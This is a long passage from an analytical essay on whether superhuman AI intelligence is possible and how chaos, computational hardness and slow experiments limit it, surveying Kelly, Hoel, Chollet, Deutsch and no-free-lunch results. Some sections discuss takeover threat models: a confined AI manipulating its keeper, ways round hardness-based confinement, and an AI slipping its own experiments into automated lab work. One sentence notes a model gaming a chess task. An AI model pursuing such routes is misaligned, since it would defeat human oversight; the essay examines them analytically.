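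The AI systems could evidently judge which arguments were promising without a complete outside check. OpenAI's agents reached their Navier–Stokes solution before the Lean work began, and turning it into Lean took another 17 hours. The unit-distance proof was also an 18-page argument in ordinary language before anyone formalised it. But in mathematics, a careful reader can test each step by reasoning alone. A step in a military plan might depend on how a general will react, which can't be settled by reasoning about the plan.

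Some parts of strategy can be tested quickly. A program written to break into a computer either gets in or doesn't, and engineers can try many designs in simulation. An AI would probably find new methods in these areas sooner than in diplomacy or politics, where it would have to rely on slower and more visible trials.

The lack of automatic checks also makes defense harder. Mathematicians could accept the Riemann proof within a day, without understanding it, because a computer had checked every line. A government that obtained an AI's plan of the same length would have no tool like Lean to check it, and might not be able to tell whether the plan was dangerous or nonsense.

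## Arguments that there is no higher kind of intelligence

Some critics think there is no level of intelligence above ours for an AI to reach. They give two contradictory reasons. Some say that no mind is general and that each handles some problems well and others badly, so a machine could only have different specialities. Others say that human minds are already as general as minds can be, so a machine could only be faster or have more memory.

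### Many abilities and no ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, lists five objections in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium. The first is that intelligence is not a single quantity. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody knows how to rank a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus by intelligence. Biologists gave up the idea of a ladder of life with humans at the top because bacteria and cockroaches have been evolving for as long as we have, and Kelly thinks we should give up the idea of a ladder of minds too.

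He also argues that human minds evolved for survival on this planet and are not general, and that AI systems won't be either. Engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a machine built for every kind of thinking would be like a Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none very well. Machines can outrun and outlift people, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does. His other objections concern the resources needed to imitate human thought on different hardware, the lack of evidence that intelligence can grow without limit, and the need for experiments as well as thinking.

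In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a more careful version of the first objection. Suppose someone lists every type of mental task, decides how much each one matters, and calculates that an AI scores 3.56 for intelligence. Someone else could choose equally reasonable weights and get a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to combine superhuman insight with errors that few humans would make. KataGo, for example, plays Go better than any human but loses to a trick that a novice can learn to stop.

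But we can sometimes compare two minds without a single scale. If one system scores 9 at planning and 8 at persuasion, and another scores 3 and 2, the first scores higher overall whatever weights we give the two skills. The weights matter only when each system is better at something. A superintelligence would be far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, so only unusual weights could put humans ahead. A few exceptions might not help us much. Squirrels are better than people at remembering where acorns are, but that doesn't stop people from cutting down their woods. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) makes the related point that arguments about superintelligence require intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do.

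Kelly's view also gives little reassurance about unfamiliar strategies. Birds inspired people to build flying machines, but the machines that worked had propellers and fixed wings, a combination found in no animal. He expects AI to think in ways found nowhere in nature, and to help solve problems that human intelligence alone cannot. He would call such an AI different from us rather than smarter, but that label would not make its plans any easier to defend against.

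### An organism fit for every environment

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel develops the argument about trade-offs in his 2017 essay *Superintelligence is a free lunch*, later updated for his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He imagines an organism that is fitter in every environment than any species now living there. It would have to tolerate heat better than the bacteria at deep-sea vents, survive hardship better than a tardigrade (a microscopic animal), multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Evolution can't produce such an organism, because a change that helps in one environment usually does harm in others.

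Hoel thinks the same is true of minds. He argues that no single brain or network could play perfect Go, bluff at poker, factor enormous numbers, tell a funny story and plan world domination, and that even a fairly good generalist would lose to a specialist in each field. He therefore expects many kinds of AI to exist side by side, with one flying the plane and another filtering spam. He cites research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a set of fairly similar computer games.

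A superintelligence only has to beat humans, which is a much lower standard than beating every specialist at its own speciality, as his imaginary organism must. Go programs overtook the best human players without playing perfectly.

A reader of the essay replied that trade-offs don't prevent humans from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. A design must trade one ability for another only when it is already as good as its resources allow. For example, pumping up a car's flat tyres improves both its speed and its fuel economy, but the designer of a racing car may have to choose between them. The reader added that the speed of light limits every machine, but machines can be very fast by human standards.

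Hoel's argument depends on how close human minds are to the limit, but he gives no evidence that they are close. They may not be, since a human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, while a data centre has neither restriction.

Humans are also a partial counterexample from biology. People with much the same bodies live in both the Arctic and the tropics by changing their clothes, tools and houses. An AI could do something similar by writing or borrowing a specialised program whenever it needed one.

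### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel's title refers to a result about search that Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. As they later put it, any two algorithms are equivalent if we average their performance over all possible problems.

To state it exactly, we need a finite set of candidate solutions and a finite set of scores. A problem f gives each candidate a score. An algorithm a tries a candidate, sees its score, and then picks another that it hasn't tried, using only what it has seen so far. After m tries, it has a list of scores, d. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂ and any list d,

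Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂)

where P is the probability of getting exactly that list and each sum runs over every possible problem f. Any measure of success that depends only on the list therefore has the same average for every algorithm. The theorem does not cover measures such as computing time.

We can check this by hand for yes-or-no functions on two bits. There are four inputs (00, 01, 10 and 11), and each can give 0 or 1, so there are 2⁴, or 16, functions. Suppose you want to find an input that gives 1. Whichever input you try first, you succeed on 8 of the 16 functions. Of the other 8, you succeed on 4 with your second input, 2 with your third and 1 with your fourth. The remaining function gives 0 for every input. These numbers are the same for any order of search, even if you choose each input after seeing the earlier results.

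Prediction fails in the same way. Suppose you have seen that 00, 01 and 10 all give 0. Two functions fit these outputs, one that always gives 0 and one, called AND, that gives 1 only for 11. If all 16 functions are equally likely, your chance of predicting the fourth output correctly is one half. The same is true for any other three outputs, because two functions always fit them and disagree about the fourth. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) cites the general result that, averaged over all yes-or-no problems, every learner gets exactly 50 per cent of unseen cases right.

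The No Free Lunch theorems have the odd consequence that, averaged over all possible problems, a program that looks for high scores by moving towards lower ones does as well as one that moves towards higher ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares two scientists who test the same methods on their data. One adopts the method that did best, and the other the method that did worst. Averaged over all possible problems, the second scientist's predictions are just as good as the first's.

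### Why the theorem does not rule out general ability

The problems we meet are not a random selection from all possible problems, most of which have no pattern. Goldblum and colleagues measure pattern by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string of data. At most one string in 512 has a program ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, but real data usually compress a great deal.

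Goldblum and colleagues also found that very different kinds of real data have some structure in common. They took tables of data about airline delays and clicks on advertisements, arranged each row as a small image, and trained neural networks designed for computer vision on them. The networks learned to predict the outcomes, even though the images looked nothing like photographs. A learner biased toward simple patterns can therefore do well in many unrelated fields.

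The two-bit example shows why this preference helps. Suppose the function that always gives 0 is three times as likely as AND. After three zeros, someone who predicts another zero will be right three times in four. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows more generally that a free lunch exists if simpler problems are more likely than complicated ones.

Wolpert warns that to prefer one algorithm, you have to know which problems are likely and why that algorithm suits them, not just that some problems are more likely than others. In a world where simple patterns tended not to hold, a learner who looked for them would do badly. People who reject the no-free-lunch argument are therefore assuming something about the world that can't be proved mathematically, but critics of superintelligence make the same assumption whenever they learn from experience.

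*When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (McDermott, 2019) describes a sharper version of the theorem. All algorithms do equally well on a set of problems if and only if every way of shuffling a problem's scores among the candidate solutions produces a problem that is also in the set. Many practical problems fail this condition. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the task is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. Two routes that share most of their roads have similar lengths. Shuffling the lengths at random would nearly always produce route lengths that no map could have.

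McDermott divides problems into those whose early results give good hints, those whose early results mislead, and those with no pattern, which are by far the most numerous. An algorithm that does well on problems with good hints does worse on the misleading ones. Humans may likewise do better than lizards on some problems and worse on others, mostly ones that neither species ever meets.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, SE Gyges compares the misuse of these theorems to the creationist argument that useful proteins are too rare for evolution to have found them. Both treat an enormous number of possibilities as if someone were drawing from them at random. Gyges makes the same complaint about Yudkowsky, who often appeals to the vast number of possible minds, since developers don't pick a mind at random either. The complaint is a fair warning to both sides, because we can't work out how many strategies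 would succeed just from the number open to an AI.

### What "more general" could mean

In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky uses coins to explain generality. A predictor that always gives heads a 73 per cent chance is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73 per cent of the time, but bad for nearly every other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession is more general. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). If the first 100 flips include 73 heads, the rule gives 74/102, or about 73 per cent, which nearly matches the specialist. If they include 7 heads, it gives 8/102, or about 8 per cent, while the specialist still gives 73. A person is more general still. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the probability Laplace's rule gives for heads approaches one in three, but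 a person soon sees the pattern and predicts every flip.

Each of these predictors does well in more kinds of environment than the one before, with only a small loss in performance. Laplace's rule starts out worse than a specialist that happens to have the right number built in, but the gap soon becomes small. This is evidence against Kelly's assumption that a general tool must be much worse at each job, at least for problems that a learner can master quickly.

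In 2007 the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formula for generality in *Universal Intelligence*:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment. V is the average total reward the agent earns in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight. The sum runs over every environment a computer could simulate.

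Suppose there are only three environments, with descriptions of 2, 3 and 10 bits and weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1,024. A specialist that is perfect in the first and useless in the others has a weighted total of 0.25. A generalist that scores 0.8 in every environment has a higher total, about 0.30, even though the specialist beats it in the most heavily weighted environment.

Hoel uses this measure to illustrate the idea of intelligence as a dial that someone could turn up indefinitely. He thinks humans would score low on it, because we are very bad at most possible problems, such as finding the two pixels of identical colour on a screen. But the formula gives simpler problems more weight, so a huge number of complicated problems can matter less than a few simple ones. Nobody knows how humans would score. No program can calculate K for every environment, and K also depends on the programming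 language.

The formula shows that "more general than a human" can have a definite meaning, but not that anyone could build such a system, because it leaves out how long an agent needs to think. It is also a poor measure of the abilities that matter most in a conflict. In the example, the third environment adds less than 0.001 to the generalist's score. If that were the only environment with people in it, an agent could be hopeless at dealing with people and still get almost the same score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel would add that simplicity is only one of many reasonable ways to weight environments.

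### Whether the specialists have won

Hoel later conceded that part of his prediction was wrong. In a note added to the essay, he wrote that single systems now did very well at several tasks without switching between separate modules, and that he expected to see AI as general as a human in his lifetime. He still thought true superintelligence was impossible.

AI has become more general since then. A single language model can now write computer programs, prove theorems and do the engineering for a research project without being redesigned for each task. Goldblum and colleagues describe the same trend over a longer period. Researchers once designed separate methods for images and text, then used a different neural network structure for each, and now use one structure, the transformer, for both.

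Specialised systems have survived where the task is narrow and stable. A chess engine still plays better chess than a language model, but it can do nothing else. Bondarenko and colleagues found that a language model told to beat a strong engine may try to win by means other than playing better chess. General systems also use specialised ones. For example, AlphaEvolve's language model writes programs that search for a particular mathematical object.

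None of this refutes Hoel's claim about superintelligence, because a system can match humans in many fields without far exceeding them in nearly all. But it weakens his reason for the claim, because he expected trade-offs to keep AI systems specialised and they turned out to be much milder than he thought. He would need further evidence to show that they become severe just above the human level.

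### Chollet on intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, gave another version of the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He cited the no-free-lunch theorem, but relied more on the claim that a mind works only in the situation that shaped it. He argued that humans and octopuses are each good at their own way of life, and that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without other people, he wrote, never fully acquire language. He added that people with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power, because most of what humans can do depends on books, tools and institutions outside any one brain.

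Franklin's expedition supports Chollet on the last point, since its men starved where the Netsilik had lived for centuries. In reply, Yudkowsky accepts that every mind needs some experience of its surroundings, but questions how much it needs. People have walked on the Moon, where no ancestor of ours lived, because the Moon has enough in common with the Earth for learning from experience to work there too. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing only the rules of Go to far beyond human strength in three days. However, Go is an unusually favourable case, because a program can play millions of games against itself, whereas it can't practise against real governments in the same way.

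Yudkowsky also denies that the most gifted people show where the limit of intelligence lies. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genes, each carried by half the population. Only one person in 1,024 would have all ten, so natural selection could hardly favour the combination. Complex abilities therefore tend to be universal, and even a genius has nearly the same brain design as everyone else, so we can learn very little from the small range of human ability about what a different design could do.

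Chollet's best point is that ability depends on tools and accumulated knowledge, but an AI would start with much of that knowledge. His argument is therefore more useful for predicting how quickly an AI could improve than for deciding whether it could surpass us.

His later work leaves more room for comparing the intelligence of different systems. In a podcast interview, AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he still objected that the idea of an intelligence explosion relies on an unstated definition of intelligence. His paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it gets. According to *Notes on 'On the Measure of Intelligence'* (2022), he thinks most progress in AI has been on specific tasks, and that a really intelligent system would have to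 handle general ones. He still measures intelligence over a chosen range of tasks, but if one system can learn new skills more efficiently than another, a machine could in principle learn them more efficiently than humans.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes the opposite view from Kelly and Hoel. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that human minds are already completely general in the way that matters most. He starts with what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small improvement to a system suddenly gives it unlimited reach.

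Number systems are one of his examples. The largest ordinary Roman numeral is M, for 1,000, so writing a million would take a thousand Ms unless someone invented a new symbol. In our system, a digit's value depends on its position, and ten digits are enough to write any whole number. A later system could be more convenient, but it couldn't express any whole number that ours can't.

Computers made a similar jump. Early calculating machines each did a fixed set of tasks, but a universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. An old laptop with enough storage could run a supercomputer's program, but more slowly.

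Deutsch believes that people made this jump for explanations. He calls them universal explainers, meaning that they can create and understand any explanation that any other being or machine could. In his view, a person could form any explanation a machine formed, given enough time and memory. People can add to both with paper and computers. He compares the belief that some things lie forever beyond human understanding to a belief in the supernatural.

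This would answer Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees never made the jump and we did, so no similar gap can exist above us. It could also explain Bostrom's other example, people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but can still work out that two tunes are the same by comparing their written scores.

However, the theorem about computers is about carrying out steps, and understanding involves more than that. A person could work through an AI's program on paper and arrive at the same plan without seeing why it would succeed. Mathematicians can easily prove that ten digits can express every whole number, but nobody has a comparable proof that people can understand everything that can be explained. Deutsch's evidence is the success of science, which has explained things very remote from everyday life. That makes his view plausible, but the evidence covers only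 explanations that people have already found.

His claim is also hard to test. A clear explanation of a computer proof that is too long for anyone to read would support it, but if mathematicians failed to find one for fifty years, he could still say they needed more time.

### Time, memory and late understanding

Even if Deutsch is right, his argument rules out only the part of grade three made up of strategies that people could not understand however long they studied. An AI could still use known methods better than we do, or find new ones that we could follow once we saw them. It could also use a strategy that depends on facts we don't know, just as the air conditioner depends on physics that the eleventh-century homeowner didn't know. Deutsch would correctly say that the homeowner could learn the physics, but that would take much longer than an afternoon.

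Time and memory may be the differences that matter. Kelly argues that all computation is equivalent if you ignore time, but that in the real world time can mean life or death. If an AI thought 10,000 times as fast as a person, a person would need 10,000 hours, or about five working years, to retrace an hour of its planning.

Memory causes a similar problem, because a person can't think about everything in their notes at once. A plan with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs of parts that might affect each other. Someone who checked one pair a minute for eight hours a day would need nearly three years, and would still miss any effect that involved three parts together.

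Deutsch would point out that people could use computers to check faster. But in a contest, they would need computers about as capable as their opponent's, and they would have to trust conclusions they hadn't had time to follow.

Understanding also has to come early enough to be useful. During the Second World War, Polish and then British codebreakers read German messages enciphered with the Enigma machine. Germany had many able mathematicians who could have followed the method if someone had shown it to them. But the British government kept the codebreaking secret until the 1970s, and by the time the public could buy books about it, the war had been over for nearly thirty years.

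## What chaos, hard computation and slow experiments rule out

Even if minds far better than ours are possible, some tasks may be too hard for any mind. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) point out that a superintelligence could have little room to outdo people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that nobody, human or machine, can do it well. The essay opens a series on the second kind of task, published by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. Heninger and Johnson assume that the machine has unlimited thinking power and memory but must obey the laws of physics.

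The usual candidates for limits on a superintelligent AI's strategies are chaos, the difficulty of certain computations, and the need for experiments. Such a limit would matter because it would rule out whole classes of plans at once, including plans nobody has thought of.

### Why better measurements buy so little

A system is chaotic if small errors in what you know about it grow exponentially. Let δ be the error in your first measurement and λ the rate at which errors grow, so that the error after a time t is δe^(λt). Let Δ be the largest error you can tolerate before the forecast becomes useless. The error reaches Δ at time

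T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

so T is how far ahead you can forecast. Better instruments reduce δ, but δ is inside a logarithm. If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A measurement a thousand times as precise then adds ln(1,000)/0.35 days, which is about 20. To gain another 20 days, you would have to improve the measurement a thousandfold again.

Heninger and Johnson conclude that extra intelligence soon stops helping with long forecasts of chaotic systems. Instruments have finite precision, calculations involve rounding, and quantum effects prevent anyone from measuring a starting state perfectly. A superintelligence could still predict averages and typical patterns, perhaps better than we can. For example, you can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing the weather on any particular day.

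The real atmosphere seems to be even harder to forecast than the formula implies. Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, ran a conventional physics-based model several times from almost identical starting states and measured how quickly the runs diverged. When errors were as large as those in today's forecasts, a typical wind error doubled about every two days. The formula implies that reducing the starting errors a thousandfold would then add about 20 days to the forecast range, but the total range levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

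It levelled off because very small errors grow much faster than large ones, especially around storm clouds, and then spread to larger and larger weather systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an error takes 5 days to spread from large storms to the whole globe, and that each smaller-scale step takes 60 per cent as long as the next larger one. An infinitely small error then takes 5 + 3 + 1.8 + … = 12.5 days to spread across the globe. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed a limit of this sort in 1969. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, traces the better-known story of the butterfly effect to a simpler model he published in 1963. In that model, which has only three equations, better measurements always extend the forecast.

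### What AI weather models have changed

AI weather models learn from decades of past weather, and most don't solve the equations of fluid motion. Pangu-Weather was the first to slightly outperform the leading conventional model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The centre put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025. These models need far less computing power than conventional ones and are about as accurate, so they have clearly improved forecasting within the usual range, but it is less clear whether they can forecast further ahead.

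*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) provides the best evidence that weather might be predictable more than 30 days ahead. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting state so that the AI model GraphCast more closely matched the weather that followed. This reduced the error after ten days by 86 per cent on average. In a smaller set of cases fitted over a longer period, the forecasts still had some skill after 33 days.

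But they had to know the outcome to find these starting states, and nobody has shown how to find them in advance. The adjustments may also have compensated for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim gave the same starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21 per cent at most. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), a follow-up, reports that keeping the original starting state and adjusting GraphCast itself improved the forecasts by about as much as adjusting the starting state had. So a good fit isn't enough to tell whether the error came from the measurements or the model. Vonich and Hakim partly separated the two by keeping only the changes to the starting state that helped both models. This narrowed the gap between the models' improvements from 64 per cent to 10 per cent.

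Selz and Craig also tested six AI models, and none reproduced the butterfly effect in a physically consistent way. Some behaved as if better measurements could extend a forecast forever. In others, the gain from better measurements levelled off, but only because of numerical noise, which disappeared in two models when they ran on a different kind of processor. The models probably never learned how tiny errors grow, because the weather records they trained on contain errors about a thousand times as large as those in the test. Their long forecasts are therefore weak evidence that the atmosphere is predictable that far ahead. The conventional model could be wrong too, but the two-week limit has held so far.

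### Acting without a long forecast

A commenter on a discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argued that a capable AI system asked to solve a problem would look for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things, just as you can build a house with a good roof without knowing next month's weather.

Another post in the AI Impacts series, *You can't predict a game of pinball*, argues that chaos limits skill as well as prediction. Nobody could predict a pinball's path beyond about 12 bounces, because by then quantum uncertainty in the launch would have grown to the size of the table. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI and statistics, replied that the best players can still keep a ball in play for days. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a ramp that reliably brings it back, so it rarely enters the chaotic part of the table.

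Gwern's second point is that feedback can replace prediction. Suppose you are balancing a pole on your hand and any lean doubles every second. If you do nothing, a one-millimetre lean grows to about a metre in ten seconds. A machine that corrects the pole 100 times a second lets the lean grow by only 0.7 per cent between corrections, so it never has to predict where the pole would be after ten seconds without correction. Fusion researchers confine hot plasma in a similar way, with fast but fairly simple controllers. Gwern adds that speed, accurate prediction and strong interventions can substitute for one another.

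I think he goes too far when he suggests that chaos makes a system easy to steer. He writes that if a butterfly could start a hurricane, a wingbeat somewhere else could stop one. That may be true, but to choose the right wingbeat you would have to forecast the effects of each, which chaos prevents. Feedback works on the pole because the machine can keep measuring it and can push hard enough to correct it.

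Chaos therefore counts against one kind of story about superintelligence. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) describes stories in which a confined AI makes a remark that slightly changes its keeper's tone of voice in the next conversation, which sets off a chain of events too complex for any human to follow. No amount of intelligence would make such a chain reliable if it passed through enough chaotic steps. Heninger and Johnson suspect that chaos in the brain makes some human behaviour unpredictable in principle, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder. An AI could still adjust to each of its keeper's replies, but only if it kept talking to its keeper, and each conversation would give people another chance to notice what it was doing.

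### When each extra item doubles the work

Suppose you have a set of objects, each with a weight and a value, and want to fill a bag with the most valuable collection it can carry. Each object is either in or out, so n objects give 2ⁿ collections. For 50 objects, a computer that checks a billion collections a second needs 13 days. A computer a million times as fast could check every collection of only 70 objects in the same time, because a million is about 2²⁰. Another million-fold speedup would add 20 more objects.

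Some methods are faster than checking every collection, but nobody knows one that stays fast on every version of this problem as it grows. The problem belongs to a large family called NP-complete problems, whose answers are easy to check but apparently hard to find. A fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Nearly all specialists believe no such method exists, though nobody has proved it.

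Some writers use results like these to argue that AI can't become vastly powerful. The technologist Ramez Naam pointed out that chemists get trillions of times as much computing for a dollar as they did in the 1950s and still can't simulate many molecules exactly. He suggested that designing minds may be similarly hard. Suppose the effort needed rises with the square of the intelligence you want. An AI twice as capable as the team that built it could then design a mind only about 1.4 (√2) times as capable as that team, or 70 per cent as capable as the AI itself. On this view, self-improvement would soon stall.

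Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, wants to use hard problems as a defence. Cryptographers already protect messages by making an attacker solve a problem that appears to be hard for any computer, however clever its program. Adams argues that if people confined an AI behind similar problems, its intelligence wouldn't matter. He admits he has no worked-out design.

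### Ways round a hard problem

One of Gwern's replies to this line of argument, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, is that hardness theorems mostly concern the worst cases, and typical cases can be much easier. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that even if a problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete ones, any particular case may have a regularity that someone can exploit. In the travelling salesman problem, a standard example, the number of routes becomes astronomical after a few dozen cities, but programs have found the exact shortest route through as many as 85,900.

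An approximate answer to a hard problem is often enough. By 2007 a program had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 per cent longer than the shortest possible, or less than 5 extra kilometres on a journey of 10,000. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, argues that machines could defeat us without perfect solutions to hard problems if their rules of thumb were better than ours.

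People also replace problems they can't solve with easier ones. A warehouse robot that sees badly can navigate by barcodes on the floor. Gwern's best example is espionage. Trying every 128-bit encryption key at a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years. According to documents that Edward Snowden leaked, the US National Security Agency seldom needed to break good encryption directly. It intercepted computers in the post and planted hardware in them, tapped cables that carried unencrypted data, and obtained keys through court orders or theft. Hard mathematics therefore protects only against direct attacks on the encryption, so Adams would also have to secure the computers, the cables and the people who hold the keys.

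Gwern also rejects Naam's arithmetic. An AI can copy itself, so it never has to accept a successor only 70 per cent as good, and it can acquire more computers when progress slows. Even if each improvement were harder to make than the last, a small advantage could still be decisive. Gwern calculates from the players' ratings that the best chess program of 2016 would score about 94 per cent in single games against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. Over a five-game match, its chance of winning rises to about 99.8 per cent.

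These replies work better for some problems than for others, partly because approximate answers are not always useful. A route that is nearly the shortest saves nearly as much fuel, but a key with one wrong digit doesn't work. For some problems, mathematicians have proved that even a good approximation is as hard to find as the exact answer. A commenter on a discussion of *Complexity no bar to AI* defended complexity theory as a decent guide to what is hard in practice, especially for average cases and approximate answers. That seems right, but people still have to study each problem before relying on its difficulty, since Go is also hard in the formal sense and programs surpassed the best human players.

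### Facts that no one can deduce

Naam also used protein folding as an example of a hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. If each of 100 links could take 3 positions, there would be 3¹⁰⁰ possible shapes, about 5 followed by 47 zeros. In the 1990s mathematicians proved that finding the best fold is NP-hard even in simplified models. Yet real proteins usually fold within seconds, presumably because evolution kept the ones that fold easily. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein shapes about as accurately as laboratories could measure them. It avoided the hard computation by learning from measurements that people had spent decades making.

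Experiments set a different kind of limit from computation. Suppose a million explanations fit everything we know equally well. The best possible yes-or-no experiment rules out half of them, so you need 20 experiments to be sure of finding the right one, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Testing the explanations one at a time would take about 500,000 experiments on average. The best experimenter could therefore be 25,000 times as efficient as someone using that method, but no experimenter could guarantee an answer in 19 experiments. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, a personal research note, cites proofs that any learning program likewise needs a minimum amount of data.

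If each of the 20 experiments took a week and depended on the result of the one before, they would take 20 weeks. A clever planner might save time by numbering the explanations in binary, designing one experiment for each digit, and running them all at once. That would give the answer in a week, but real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly.

Nobody knows how much a superintelligence could learn from the data we already have. In the story "That Alien Message" (2008), Yudkowsky claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity as a possible theory by the third frame. But the video couldn't confirm the theory, because relativity changes Newton's prediction for the apple by roughly one part in a billion, which is too small a difference to show up in an image with a thousand rows of pixels.

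Even so, existing data can hold answers for a long time before anyone sees them. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory. In 1915, Einstein used those observations to support his own theory, without a new experiment. A superintelligence might find many more such cases.

The same disagreement appears in the comments on the pinball post. One commenter imagined an AI that had read everything written about spinach and some disease. He guessed that if the original studies put the risk anywhere between 30 and 70 per cent, the AI might narrow the range to between 56 and 68 per cent but would then need new measurements. Gwern replied that such a limit applies only to that question, and that nobody knows in advance where the limits lie for others. He is right that the example doesn't establish a universal limit, but some questions do stay open until someone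 does the experiment, as the commenter argued.

### What protein prediction did and did not need

Both sides can cite AlphaFold. It learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 each, measuring those structures would have cost about $17 billion. AlphaFold also used the amino acid sequences of many related proteins. When one amino acid mutates during evolution, another that touches it in the folded protein often changes to match, so the sequences contain clues about which parts lie close together.

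DeepMind reported in 2021 that laboratories had determined the structure of only 17 per cent of the amino acids in human proteins, while AlphaFold made confident predictions for 58 per cent. By 2022 it had predicted more than 200 million structures. The existing data evidently contained much that people had not managed to extract, but someone starting in 1971 with an empty archive could not have trained AlphaFold, however fast they thought.

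Predicting a protein's shape also leaves many questions for experiments to answer. Many proteins change shape as they work, and some stretches of protein have no fixed shape. Chemists still test how strongly a promising drug binds to its target, and doctors still test whether it helps or harms patients. Another commenter on the pinball post observed that people can now design an mRNA vaccine in two days, but may take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. The two-day design relied on years of earlier experiments with related viruses. Faster thinking would have done little to speed up testing, manufacture and approval, although people could shorten that period by accepting more risk.

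### Laboratories that run themselves

AI can speed up experiments as well as plan them. In 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation, described Robin, an AI system that looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, proposed experiments and analysed the results, while people did the laboratory work. It suggested ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which had a promising effect on cells in a dish. Nobody had yet shown that the drug helps patients with dry macular degeneration.

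In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment that needed less human work. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, Ginkgo's robots tested them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. Over six rounds, the robots ran more than 36,000 reactions. OpenAI said this reduced the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. People still prepared and loaded the chemicals, and the main results concerned one easily measured protein.

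The robots could test about 6,000 mixtures per round, but the AI still had to wait for each round to finish before learning from it. Automation therefore helps most when a test is small, quick and easy to repeat. It helps much less with a drug trial that has to follow patients for five years, or with a technology that needs a new factory. Computer simulations can replace some experiments, but only where people know the relevant laws well enough and the calculation is feasible.

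### Which general solutions remain possible

Chaos rules out any plan that is never adjusted after it starts and depends on exact events far ahead in a chaotic system. If specialists are right about NP-complete problems, no fast method can solve every large case exactly. A method that depends on a fact the existing data don't settle can't reliably work the first time.

Chaos, hard computation and slow experiments don't rule out a solution like smallpox vaccination. Health workers couldn't predict where the next outbreak would start, and they never calculated the best order in which to visit villages. Vaccinating the people around each new case was enough. Jenner needed experiments to establish vaccination, but it then worked against outbreaks nobody had foreseen.

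Yudkowsky's idea of making cells programmable also breaks no known physical law, since living cells already respond to chemical instructions. But working out which instructions are safe would probably take a very large number of experiments. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that a superintelligence would have to obey the same physical laws as we do, and suggests that some of its inventions might look familiar for that reason. A familiar-looking machine could still be far better than ours.

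An AI that needed experiments for a hostile plan would have to order materials, use equipment and wait for results, all of which people could watch for. That protection weakens as laboratories hand more of their work to AI. If a system already chose thousands of mixtures a week for its owners, it could add a few of its own, and catching them would require someone who knew enough chemistry to question their purpose.

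## Whether better strategy overcomes greater resources

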